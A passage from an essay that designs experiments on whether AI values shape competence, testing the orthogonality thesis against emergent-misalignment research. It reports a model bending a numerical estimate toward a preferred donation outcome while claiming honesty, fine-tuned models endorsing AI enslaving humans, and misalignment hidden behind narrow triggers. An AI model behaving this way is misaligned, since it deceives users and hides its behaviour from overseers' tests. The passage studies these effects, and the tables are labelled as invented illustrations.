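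(60 − 45) − (80 − 79) = 15 − 1 = 14 points

This calculation assumes that, if the values had made no difference, both scores would have fallen by the same amount. That might be wrong, because any further training may make a model forget rare knowledge sooner than common knowledge. Researchers should therefore give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on neutral material. If the copy's harmful score also fell much further than its harmless score, forgetting would explain at least part of the 14 points.

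A second problem is that the 14 points may measure reluctance. Reading the model's reasoning won't always reveal it. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said a donation would go to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate was above or below a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at about 54 million and revised its figure step by step to 36 million, while repeatedly insisting it was giving its honest best estimate.

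Researchers could split the harmful task into questions that don't reveal its purpose. If the model answers all of them as well as it did before the training, it still has the knowledge, though it might have become worse at combining the answers. Researchers could also retrain the model briefly on a few harmful examples. A quick recovery would suggest that the ability had survived, as it did in the pruning experiments. A loss that remained after both checks would be good evidence for the coupling view.

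If the gap were zero, researchers would need to check that the training had changed the model's values, because it might only have taught the model to recognise and refuse certain requests.

### Invented know-how

Researchers could control exposure completely by teaching a model about a fictional island with invented plants and creatures. One set of rules would determine which mixtures of red plants affect the creatures, and an unrelated set would do the same for blue plants. Because nobody has written about the island, no model would have prior knowledge of these rules.

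The researchers teach one copy of a model that red mixtures heal the creatures and blue mixtures make them ill. They teach another copy the reverse. Each copy sees equally many harmful and harmless examples, and the researchers record how many it needs before it gets 90% of new mixtures right. These figures are also invented:

| | Examples needed, red rules | Examples needed, blue rules |
|---|---|---|
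| Copy taught that red heals and blue harms | 400 | 500 |
| Copy taught that blue heals and red harms | 480 | 420 |

The harmful rules took an average of 490 examples to learn and the healing rules 410. The 80 extra examples can't be due to one set of rules being harder, since each set was harmful for one copy and harmless for the other. If the pattern held across many copies, it would suggest that a harmful purpose slows learning. Equal averages would favour neutrality, even though the two sets of rules had nothing in common.

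Harm to imaginary creatures may not affect a model's performance. Yi and colleagues found lower scores for bad characters in plainly fictional scenes, so fiction may be enough to produce an effect, but their result has other possible causes. Researchers could describe the creatures as real, but that would mean deceiving the model.

Learning the harmful rules might also change the model's values, in which case the researchers might no longer be testing a well-disposed agent. Training on much less harmful material has had this effect.

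### Insecure code

The nearest existing experiment comes from a study led by Jan Betley, first released in 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026 and summarised in Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time.

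It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this change emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that help to explain the cause. In one, the model learned from secure code. In the other, it learned from the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original study.

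*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version write insecure code about as often as models trained on the unexplained version. The teaching version therefore didn't work merely by preventing the model from learning to write insecure code. Two models can write insecure code about equally often even though only one of them also praises tyranny.

Later tests made the contrast less clear. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching version. The copies gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the user mentioned preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

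The same study found that models can tie bad behaviour to quite narrow settings. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe and contained no fish. Its answers to ordinary questions showed no misalignment, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The training had evidently caused misalignment that ordinary tests didn't reveal.

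### What the model learns along with the code

A programmer who secretly gives a customer unsafe code has the same skill as a teacher who writes that code for a class. A model that learns to imitate them has to predict how each would behave elsewhere, and the programmer seems more likely to be a bad person.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for roughly this explanation. They wrote 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either good or bad advice. Only bad advice produced broad misalignment, and it did so on every subject. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Inside the fine-tuned models, the researchers found patterns of activity associated with unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned,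 and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

These characters probably come from what people write. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and doing harm.

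Safety training isn't needed for the effect. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned a helpful-only GPT-4o on bad advice, so the effect can't just come from undoing a habit of refusing. They also produced it by reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and no bad examples to copy. A score contains very little information about how to act like a villain, which suggests that the model could already do so.

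The experiments show that present models don't learn behaviour and values separately by default. It seems easier to train a model that is broadly malicious than one that sabotages code but is otherwise kind. This fits the oblique view, on which some combinations of mind and goal are more natural than others. But the teaching control used the same code, which shows that the link depends on what the examples imply about the programmer's intentions. Orgad and colleagues also weakened the link by removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow bad behaviour but generalised it less.

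Emergent misalignment is a weak test of the coupling view because it concerns what models are inclined to do, not how well they do it. GPT-4o had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about security flaws before the experiment, so the 6,000 fine-tuning examples changed its behavior more than its knowledge.

The same models could still support a better test. The model trained on unexplained insecure code and the one trained on the teaching version have nearly the same know-how but behave very differently. If values shape competence, the malicious model should do better on harmful tasks than on harmless ones, relative to the teaching model. Researchers could also retrain the malicious model to behave well and test it again. Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment caused by training on insecure code could be suppressed with 200 harmless examples, which are too few to teach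 much chemistry or programming.

The experiments would have to check for a general loss of capability. Dubiński and colleagues cite an accuracy of 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for a model with broad emergent misalignment, which they describe as a fall. A malicious model might give wrong answers because it has become less capable or because it is lying. Mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers would separate these explanations better than questions that invite a lie.

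Some evidence suggests that good and bad characters use the same machinery. A research summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a probe, a simple program that reads a model's preferences from its internal activity. The researchers trained the probe on a helpful assistant, but it also predicted and steered the choices of an evil persona whose preferences tended to be the opposite. This resembles the drug-design program that could search for either safe or toxic molecules, but here the reversal happened inside a language model.

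### Can today's models refute a claim about possible agents?

The orthogonality thesis could still be true even if the experiments above all favoured the coupling view and well-disposed models turned out to be bad at harmful work however hard they tried. That result would not rule out an agent with harmful goals that is good at such work. For evidence against the thesis, researchers would have to find that agents with harmful final goals were less intelligent in general, including at mathematics and other neutral work.

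Even that finding wouldn't refute Bostrom's claim, which is about what agents could exist. If every malicious model that researchers trained turned out to be stupid, the cause might be the training method or the text the models learned from. Similarly, nobody had run a recorded mile in under four minutes before Roger Bannister did in 1954, and some people may have taken the earlier failures as a sign that nobody could.

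Repeated failure is much better evidence when a theory explains it. Engineers reject perpetual motion machines both because every earlier one stopped and because conservation of energy explains why the next one will stop too. A critic of the orthogonality thesis would similarly need to explain why a harmful goal must damage intelligence in any agent, and to show in experiments that the damage appears where the explanation predicts.

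Success is easier to demonstrate, because a single highly capable agent with a stable harmful final goal would show that this combination is possible at that level of intelligence. Emergently misaligned models aren't yet clear cases. They give malicious answers only some of the time, training on a few hundred examples can change them back, and saying that AI should enslave humans doesn't show that a model would work towards it for years. Even a clearer case would leave open whether the combination is possible for agents far more intelligent than any that exist.

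Experiments can provide more evidence against stronger versions of the thesis. Arbital's entry holds that wanting an achievable goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, and Armstrong makes a claim about machines that people could actually build. Both claims have implications for how much training it takes to produce equally capable agents with different final goals. Researchers could measure this if they could first establish that the agents really had those goals. Suppose harmful goals needed 5%, 20% and then 80% more training over three successive generations of models, whichever training method the researchers used. The strong form would then be hard to defend, although anyone willing to do the extra training could still produce an agent with a harmful goal.

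The convergence view is just as hard to refute with present models, because its supporters can always say that the models aren't yet intelligent enough. It would be easier to test if supporters named in advance a level of ability, such as proving major open theorems without help, at which they expected a model's goals to start changing, whatever goals its developers had trained it to have.
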